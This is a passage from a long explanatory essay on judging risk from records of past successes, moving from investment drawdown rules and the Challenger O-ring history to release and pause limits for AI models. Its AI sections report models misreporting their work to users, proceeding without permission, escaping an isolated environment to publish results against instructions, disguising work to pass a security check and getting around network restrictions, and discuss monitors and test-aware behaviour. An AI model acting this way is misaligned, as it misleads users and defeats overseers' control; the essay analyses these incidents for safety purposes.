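If Varma's data omit closed funds, the omission is unlikely to explain his results for the ETFs he names, which track the American, Japanese and British stock markets. A whole market seldom loses nearly all its value, and an index replaces companies that fail. The omission could matter more for ETFs that invest in a single industry or use borrowed money.

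Sound portfolios also fall often enough to make a tight stop expensive. CXO Advisory describes simulations in which an idealised portfolio had a 43 percent chance of a 20 percent drawdown within ten years, and a 55 percent chance when the simulation used actual monthly returns of the American stock market since 1926. A stop at 20 percent would close more than half of the portfolios in the second simulation, although nothing about them had deteriorated.

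The same simulations support drawdown rules for investors who believe that a strategy's performance tends to worsen over time. That belief is more plausible for a fund that depends on a manager's skill than for an ETF that tracks an index. Varma's results are therefore only weak evidence against using drawdown rules as Van Hemert and colleagues recommend, to detect managers who have lost their ability to outperform.

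## What a record of safe launches can show

By January 1986, the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times and every crew had come home. No failed flights had been left out of this record, because there had been none. On the 25th flight, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the disaster to a joint in one of the two booster rockets, where hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings, and NASA had treated their safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

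### The limit after no failures

Suppose each launch fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n launches all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long run of successes unlikely, so one can reject every value of p for which the run would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

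The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 cases, as a reminder to surgeons who report operations without complications.

| Launches, all successful | 95% upper limit on the chance of failure | 3/n |
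|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 24 | 12% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

After 24 safe flights, a failure rate of 1 in 9 was still consistent with the Shuttle's record. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the risk ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The flights gave little evidence for choosing between these estimates, because 24 successes in a row have a 79 percent chance if the risk is 1 in 100 and a 99.98 percent chance if it is 1 in 100,000. Supporting the managers' figure from flights alone would have taken about 300,000 successes in a row.

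Feynman looked at the history of other solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it a little under 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crews. A former head of reliability at the agency told IEEE Spectrum, in *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), that "statistics don't count for anything". By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two of its 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

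The 95 percent describes how often the method works, not the probability that the true risk is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about the risk before any launches. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses 167 patients who had no serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists use to improve images. The rule of three puts the risk at up to 1.8 percent, but the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients. With one plausible set of prior beliefs based on that figure, a doctor could be 95 percent sure that the new agent's risk was below 0.11 percent. The prior assumption needs evidence too, because someone who assumed that the Shuttle was as safe as an airliner could have kept that belief after 24 successful flights.

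Using the upper limit for a false-alarm rate can also be the less cautious choice, because it makes an alarm look less serious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Until then the test had produced no false positives, like a cutoff that has never stopped a good case. If its false-positive rate was the upper limit of 3 in 13,000, Bayes' rule gives the baby about a 2 percent chance of having the disorder. With the researchers' own estimate of 1 in 14,000, the chance is about 5 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several upper limits in one calculation compounds the pessimism.

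### Independent, comparable and fully reported

The formula assumes that launches are independent. If each batch of seals were used for four launches, and those four always succeeded or failed together, the 24 launches would count as only six, and the limit would rise from 12 to 39 percent.

The formula assumes constant risk, but it still limits the average risk of past launches if their risks differed, as long as the launches were independent. This is because unequal risks make an unbroken run of successes less likely than equal risks with the same average. That average may be a poor guide to the next launch if something has changed.

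Before each flight, technicians tested the O-ring seals for leaks by pumping air between them. Over time, NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, because the putty in front of the seals could hide a leak at lower pressures. The higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, which shielded the O-rings from hot gas. In the rocket nozzle joints, the Rogers Commission found O-ring problems on 12 percent of flights at the original pressure, 56 percent after the first increase and 88 percent after the second.

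The record must also be complete. If half of all failures were recorded as successes, the upper limit on the failure rate after 24 apparent successes would double to 23 percent. Nobody could overlook the loss of a Shuttle, but damaged seals were easier to miss. The boosters from the fourth flight were lost at sea, so no one could inspect them. Inspectors found a burned O-ring after the second flight, but the reviews before the third did not cover it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background* that NASA managers insisted on softening his warning about cold weather before it went to higher reviews.

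Even a complete and accurate record can mislead if someone chose it because it was clean. Of 100 surgeons who each injure 10 percent of their patients, about four will have a perfect record after 30 operations. If only those four publish, each can quote an upper limit of 9.5 percent, which is below their true injury rate.

### The deepest erosion that ended safely

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When some came back partly burned, they began to judge the damage by the depth of the burn and to look for an acceptable maximum. After erosion on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the deepest possible burn was 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed. Based on this margin of about 5 percent, NASA recorded that the problem was not a constraint on future launches.

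In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. A backup ring held the gas but was also burned. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, told the Commission that the 0.090-inch maximum had applied only to rings that sealed. He imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every later flight. He agreed when a Commission member suggested that the criteria for flying had risen with the damage.

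The highest score that ended safely is not a safety limit. For a single success, the formula gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the risk of failure, so one safe flight at a given depth of erosion shows only that failure there is not certain. Flights with less erosion add little evidence, because the risk may rise steeply between the two depths. If one assumes that more erosion is never safer, successes at greater depths also count. But even five successes at or beyond a given depth leave an upper limit of 45 percent, and it takes 59 to lower it to 5 percent. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that sets a release limit at the worst test result of its earlier, apparently safe models.

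A cutoff set at the highest safe score also tends to rise as safe flights accumulate. If the scores are exchangeable, the next flight's score has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding all n earlier scores. NASA could measure erosion only after a flight, so a cutoff could not stop the flight that set a new record. If that flight returned safely, NASA counted its score as part of the experience that justified the next launch.

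Officials also concluded from the damage that the O-rings had "a safety factor of three". Erosion on a cold flight in January 1985 had reached a third of a ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when someone cut it one full radius deep. Feynman argued that if a bridge is designed to carry its load undamaged and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant that the designers had misunderstood something.

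He had little confidence in the calculated maximum either. The formula behind it came largely from fitting a curve to data, and some data points were twice as high as the curve, so a burn twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising.

Feynman found a similar drift in the limits for the Shuttle's main engines. NASA apparently first required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time allowed in service. The obvious engines to use were the "fleet leaders", those with the most running time. Feynman argued that a third engine that failed early might be a better guide than the two that lasted. For the turbine blades in one fuel pump, NASA replaced this requirement with a limit of 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. The last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks could have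 started well before the new limit. Some later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds.

NASA also stopped counting cracks as failures. Only a completely broken blade now counted, and by that standard no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspections to catch them, but he questioned how well anyone knew this. Three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades, and none had broken. With three engines and no failures, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent on the probability of failure.

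### The flights missing from the temperature chart

The night before Challenger's launch, people from NASA and Thiokol held a three-hour teleconference about the weather. The forecast was 31°F, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. They discussed a chart of the seven flights with damage to the O-rings in the field joints, which connect the segments of a booster. The flight at 53°F had the most incidents, but one at 75°F also had more than most. The points formed a U shape, and the participants concluded that past flights showed no effect of temperature. Some still wanted to wait until it was warmer than 53°F, but Thiokol finally recommended launching. Cherry, in *Challenger*, wonders whether people would have read the chart correctly if the flight at 75°F had had one damaged O-ring instead of two.

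The participants had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights held no information about temperature. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be 0.4 percent. (The Commission counted 20 warm flights, apparently including the one whose boosters were lost.) The chart for the teleconference showed only damaged flights, both cold and warm, which was the reverse of the construction committee's mistake of looking only at successes.

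Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, analysed the same 23 flights with logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature. Each flight had six field joints, each with a primary O-ring. For T degrees Fahrenheit, Simonoff's data give

log odds of damage to a primary O-ring = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

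At 31°F, each ring has an 82 percent chance of damage, so about five of the six would probably be damaged. (Published damage counts differ slightly, according to the University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*. The flight at 53°F had two damaged primary rings, or three damaged rings including a backup.) Dalal and colleagues estimated that a catastrophic joint failure had at least a 13 percent chance of occurring at 31°F and at least a 2 percent chance at 60°F.

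The step from damage to disaster is the least certain part of such an estimate. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988), by the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, divided this step into stages. Its model gave a 95 percent chance that the primary ring in a given joint would erode at 31°F, with a 90 percent interval from 50 to 100 percent. Gas had got past 7 of the 24 primary rings that had eroded on earlier flights, and in two of those seven cases the backup ring had eroded too. Both backups held, so the record contained no failures from which to estimate the last stage, the failure of an eroded backup ring. For two successes, the zero-failure formula allows any chance of failure up to 78 percent.

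The committee did not assign a value to this last probability. If it was 29 percent, the risk for the whole mission was 13 percent, the same as in Dalal and colleagues' estimate. If an eroded backup always failed, the risk was 39 percent.

Both analyses use only flight data and extend a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Thiokol had also fired test motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F without O-ring damage, which is some evidence against so steep a curve. But those motors lay on their sides, and the Commission criticised the tests for not reproducing flight conditions. Laboratory tests in 1985 gave a physical reason to expect O-rings to seal less well in the cold. When engineers moved apart the metal surfaces pressing on an O-ring, the ring stayed in contact with them at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The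 13 percent is a rough figure, but the case for postponing the launch did not depend on its exact value.

### Near misses judged as successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, some of whom worked at NASA, to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped checks under time pressure. In one version of the story the mission succeeded without trouble, in another a design flaw caused a problem but luck saved the mission, and in a third the same flaw ruined it. The manager made the same decisions in all three. Participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the failure.

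In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to feeling less danger, not to recalculating the odds.

Surviving a hazard can be evidence that it is less dangerous than people thought, but a near miss also shows that something went wrong, so the overall risk may be higher than it seemed. Suppose an engineer thinks that a primary seal fails on 1 flight in 100, and believes this about as firmly as if she had seen one failure in 100 flights. She knows less about the backup and gives it an even chance of holding, as if she had seen it fail once and hold once. On the next flight the primary seal fails and the backup holds. Her estimated failure rates become 2 in 101 for the primary and 1 in 3 for the backup,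 and the estimated chance that both fail rises from 0.50 to 0.66 percent. If she had recorded the flight only as a success, her estimate of the chance that both fail would have fallen.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more complacent after a near miss when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful when they saw it as one that almost did.

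### How much evidence a very small risk requires

For a system that runs continuously, hours of operation replace launches. If failures occur at a constant rate, the 95 percent upper limit on that rate after t hours without a failure is about 3/t per hour. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft control software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The target for the most critical systems was one failure per billion hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single copy or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once.

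Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what to expect from software after a clean test if one begins with almost no knowledge of its failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 91 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only a 50 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. The researchers concluded that other evidence, such as good development practices or several independently written versions of the program, could not provide confidence in a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion hours.

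Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

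A fleet of 5,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in three months, but the result would apply only to the software and roads tested, and a major update might change the risk. Kalra and Paddock also did the calculation for less serious events, which provide evidence much sooner. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. But using injuries to estimate the death rate requires knowing how often injuries lead to deaths, which may differ between self-driving cars and human drivers. The Shuttle analysts had the same difficulty in using O-ring damage to estimate the risk of losing a crew.

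### Disasters that leave no one to record them

A few disasters, such as the impact of a very large asteroid, could destroy everyone who might have recorded them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this hides part of the past from any observer. Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50 percent chance of suffering a certain catastrophe, and that observers later exist on only 10 percent of the planets it strikes. Observers then exist on 500 planets that escaped and 50 that were struck. Only 9 percent of the planets with observers have the catastrophe in their history, although its true chance was 50 percent. If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that observers exist afterwards, the share is

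PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This falls to zero as Q does. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who estimate such risks from Earth's history will be too confident, especially about the most destructive events.

Teruji Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our history is not subject to a bias like survivorship bias. The arithmetic for the 1,000 planets is correct, but it leaves out the evidence that observers gain from their own existence. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that nobody could survive is either 1 percent or 50 percent per century, and both seem equally likely at first. Ten safe centuries have a 90 percent chance of happening at the lower risk and a 0.1 percent chance at the higher one, so surviving them favours the lower risk by more than 900 to 1. If one takes survival for granted, the safe centuries were certain at either level of risk and provide no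 evidence about which is correct.

The dispute is therefore about whether to count one's own survival as evidence. One reason not to is that nobody can observe their own death. But the philosopher John Leslie pointed out that a man who survives a firing squad still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

The surgeons with perfect records show why survivors' records can mislead in other cases. Readers who see only the published records would have seen four perfect ones no matter which surgeons were lucky. If a reader had picked one surgeon before the operations began, that surgeon's perfect record would have been ordinary evidence of skill. Thomas's conclusion is persuasive if humanity is like the surgeon picked in advance. Someone who thinks we should see ourselves as a random sample of all observers who actually exist may disagree, and philosophers have not settled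 how to reason about this.

Even if survival counts as evidence, the rule of three limits what it can show. Humans have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries, so the rule puts the average chance of extinction from natural causes at no more than about 0.1 percent per century. This limit does not apply to nuclear war, which has been possible for less than a century.

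## Release and pause limits for AI systems

Before AI developers release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and most publish the limits they use to judge the results. A developer could set such a limit at the worst test result of its earlier, apparently safe models, much as NASA relied on the deepest O-ring erosion from flights that had ended safely. No published framework appears to derive a numerical limit from safe releases alone. However, developers compare new models with earlier ones in other ways, and some of these comparisons share the faults of calibrating only on successes.

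### Harm scenarios and expert judgement

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the AI evaluation organisation METR compares the policies of 12 developers. Most of the policies describe abilities that would pose a severe risk without new safeguards, and the developers check test results against these descriptions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches this level if it gives attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. Because this method starts from imagined failures, it doesn't depend on a record of past disasters, but it can still miss a kind of harm that nobody thought of.

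Someone must then decide which test results would show that a model is close to the level. Google sets "alert thresholds" for this purpose, using test results, expert assessments and other information. It acknowledges that its risk assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis". The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

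OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical levels for three areas of dangerous ability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This classification was precautionary, because doubt about the model was enough to bring in stricter controls. Success-only calibration would instead pass a model unless it looked unusual beside earlier safe ones. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic calls the High level for cyber abilities vague and finds it very unclear how much assurance about safeguards would be enough.

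An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. Deciding what was far enough was again a matter of judgement. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. In an outside analysis, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow, but its verdict depends on how Anthropic applies the new version and how competitors react. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has had the power to request an external review of the company's Risk Reports.

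### Where past releases enter the decision

If a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company may update the threshold if it judges that the model's risks are acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level. NASA's limits rose in a similar way after each safe flight. But Google's critical level stays the same, and the company has to assess the model's distance from it. The process would be much closer to NASA's if the main evidence of that distance were that earlier models had caused no harm.

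Google may also accept weaker safeguards if data suggest that few people try to misuse models at the level in question. But strong safeguards may be the reason there are few attempts. If identity checks discourage most attackers, the records will contain few attacks, and a company that removed the checks because of those records could soon see many more. Google lists the history of incidents as only one of several factors, which also include direct tests of the safeguards.

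Another factor is what people can already do with models from other companies. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. There is a good argument for this, since withholding an ability that anyone can get elsewhere protects few people. However, a rival's release doesn't show that the ability is safe.

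Two companies that reason this way can also lead each other to accept more and more risk. Suppose each is willing to release a model that raises the existing risk by up to 1 percent. If they take turns releasing models at that limit, the risk is 22 percent higher after 20 releases.

### No worse than the last released model

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had regressed from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the decision as part of the normal course of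 business.

OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* that it tracks fixed sets of tests across generations of models to find regressions on known problems. A developer could turn this comparison into a rule by releasing a new model only if it is no worse than the last one released. The rule's effect would depend heavily on how the developer defines "no worse".

Suppose the score is the share of test tasks on which a model takes an unauthorized action, and the last released model scored 2 percent. If the developer allows each new model to score up to half a percentage point higher than the one before, eight more releases could raise the score to 6 percent without breaking the developer's rule.

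Forbidding any increase does not remove the problem, because test results vary by chance. Suppose the developer runs each model on 1,000 tasks and withholds the new one only if a one-sided test at the 5 percent level finds it worse. The true rate rises by half a percentage point with each release. The table gives the approximate chance that the test detects the change.

| Models compared | True rates | Chance of detecting the increase |
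|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2.0% and 2.5% | 19% |
| Second and third | 2.5% and 3.0% | 17% |
| Third and fourth | 3.0% and 3.5% | 16% |
| Fourth and fifth | 3.5% and 4.0% | 15% |
| First and fifth | 2.0% and 4.0% | 84% |

If each comparison uses fresh test runs, there is about a 49 percent chance that all four new models pass, even though the rate has doubled by the last one. Comparing the fifth model directly with the first would probably reveal the increase. A developer that uses this kind of rule therefore needs to compare each new model with a fixed reference as well as the latest release.

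Google decides whether a new version needs another full assessment by comparing it with the last version that had one. That version may be older than the last release, so several small gains since then count together. But Google still has to judge whether the total is large enough to matter, and after each full assessment, later versions are compared with the newly assessed one.

A stricter rule errs in the other direction. Suppose the developer releases a model only if its measured score is lower than the recorded score of the last one released. Each release then sets a new record low, partly by luck. If all the candidates are equally safe and their scores differ only by chance, the tenth candidate has a 1 in 10 chance of passing, because its score must be lower than all nine before it. Retesting the old model alongside each new one would avoid this.

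All these comparisons assume that the tests measure the same thing in both models, but OpenAI points out that a newer model may recognise a test environment as artificial when an earlier one did not. A better score could then mean that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. In one OpenAI study, however, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use.

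That result favours comparing models over using a fixed cutoff. If tests exaggerate misbehaviour equally for two models, they still show which is worse. But a cutoff chosen from real use would be in the wrong place, as the StopLoss cutoff was on its second benchmark. The comparison also fails if the tests distort the newer model's behaviour more than the older one's.

### Safe releases and withheld models

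GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than a month when OpenAI shelved its successor, and OpenAI had been unable to rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. A new model's similarity to a released one is reassuring only if the released one has proved safe, and a few weeks of use can show little about rare or delayed harm.

A long record without known harm is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring is less thorough. If monitoring catches only one incident in ten, the upper limit on risk estimated from a long clean record is about ten times higher than if it caught every incident.

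In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz describes their tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. The claim is weak evidence if that reasoning could go undetected. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

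Developers must also decide how to record attempts that their safeguards block. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts a forbidden action, even if something prevents it. This seems right for judging the model, because if only completed actions counted, stronger containment would make the same model look better behaved. Blocked attempts would be recorded as successes, as were the Shuttle flights that returned with burned seals.

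The number of releases is small. Millions of conversations with one model are good evidence about that model, but they count as only one release. Even after ten safe releases, the risk for the next one could be as high as 26 percent under the zero-failure formula.

Withheld models add no data on public harm. GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld, so nobody will learn how much harm it would have done to the public, just as the construction committee never learned how the projects it stopped would have turned out.

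A later release may also fail to show whether releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have been safe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it in future versions of GPT-6. If one of those versions proves safe, that will be evidence about the model after the extra training. The test results for GPT-6.1 Astra are useful for deciding what to change, but OpenAI cannot tell from them alone how often a release would have led to harm.

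### When autonomy increases

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company built to work by itself for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When employees began to use the model, it behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

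Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, its user told it to post some results only on an internal channel. It spent about an hour looking for a way out of its isolated environment, found one and published the results on a public website. Earlier models given the same task had also overstepped their instructions, but gave up when they could not get out. In another case, the new model disguised part of its work to get past a security check and openly stated that it was doing so.

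If each attempt to get around a restriction independently has a 1 percent chance of success, a model that tries once will get through 1 percent of the time, while a model that tries up to 100 times will get through 63 percent of the time. Judging the restriction by the first model's record would therefore greatly underestimate the risk from the second.

OpenAI also found that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to an unacceptable result. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that examines a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

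This test used failures, so it could measure how well the safeguards work on them, which a record of safe runs cannot. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so they may work less well on new ones. The model also did not always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replays. After restoring limited access, OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards for several weeks.

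OpenAI presents the episode as an argument for staged release. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited, monitored use to find problems and stop before many people have access. Mowshowitz praised the pause and the company's openness in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He thinks staged release can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that repairing one symptom after another will eventually fail. OpenAI's results do not settle this disagreement. The company found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but a few weeks with one model cannot show whether the same repairs will work on later models.

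### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of admissions of similar misbehaviour followed, including a break-in at an Australian government website. California later sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The alleged count comes without the number of runs in which an incident could have happened, so it does not give a failure rate.

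OpenAI responded by pausing work that let its most capable models run code or use tools with internet access. It assessed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In August, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI linked these decisions to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra.

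Another pause followed on 20 September, when a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The model that got around the restrictions was not GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled separately.

None of these accounts attributes an incident to a limit based only on safe releases. In its July post, OpenAI blames tests and controls that suited models with shorter runs, and it concluded from the Hugging Face breach that it should not rely on isolated environments alone. The pauses followed an incident or a precautionary classification, and no score had crossed a limit taken from earlier safe models.

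OpenAI now has a more routine rule for pausing work. When its monitoring raises an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams responsible are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it covers. The rule probably catches more failures than waiting for proof would, but it also causes more false stops. OpenAI would have to investigate the alerts afterwards to learn how many of the pauses were unnecessary.

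### New tools, safeguards and users

A model can become riskier even if it doesn't change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring in the first stage and more on the model's own behaviour in the later ones.

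A clean record at one stage of release is only weak evidence of how a model will behave at the next. A model that never reached the internet from an isolated environment may have had no way to. When employees use it, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. After public release, its users will include people who try to misuse it, which employees should not have done.

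Google may skip its full assessment when it releases a model to a few trusted testers as a trial and considers the risk low. This may be reasonable for the trial, but a trial without incidents would be poor evidence of how the model would behave with hostile users. Changing the safeguards later creates the same problem, because the earlier record describes the model with its old safeguards.

### Provoking failures and arguing for safety

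Developers can answer that they look for failures rather than wait for them. Google gives models extra tools and computing power in its tests, to imitate what others may later build with them. OpenAI uses AI agents to try to provoke misbehaviour, and teams of its strongest models attack the barriers around its research systems. OpenAI also introduced a compulsory alignment test for Astra before its wider use inside the company, to check whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

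These tests improve on counting safe releases because they can show that a model can do something dangerous before it does so in public. They are less convincing when the model does nothing dangerous, since the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have detected the test. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot test a model in every possible situation, and that whether its results carry over to unfamiliar situations remains a central research question.

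A safety case is one way to bring such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. Unlike a rule based only on the highest safe score, a safety case for an AI model would require the developer to explain why any record of safe use it included applied to the new model, with its new tools and users.

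Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity. Its guidelines cover containment, monitoring, alignment tests and incident investigation.

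The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not use inside the company or by the public. Mowshowitz thinks that following them fully would be far better than current practice, but doubts that this would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the reliance on lists of known risks. OpenAI's November account of its safety reviews extends to internal and public use, which partly addresses the limited scope. Mowshowitz's worry about lists remains, because a review at every stage can still overlook the same unlisted risk.

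In December 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that all companies would share these limits and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed one. The limits could change as confidence in safety methods grew. If that confidence came mainly from the absence of disasters below the old limit, raising the limit would repeat NASA's reasoning about the O-rings. OpenAI suggests that the requirements for crossing the first limit should focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, which is more direct evidence than a lack of disasters.

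OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Moreover, perplexity measures ability, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. A model could stay within a perplexity limit and still deceive its users more often than the model before it.

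## Censored-data and truncated-data methods

An AI model that has been in public use for a month without known harm is a censored case, because its final outcome is still unknown. So is an investment that someone still holds or a building that opened last week. Anyone who counts such cases as successes when setting a cutoff will include some future failures.

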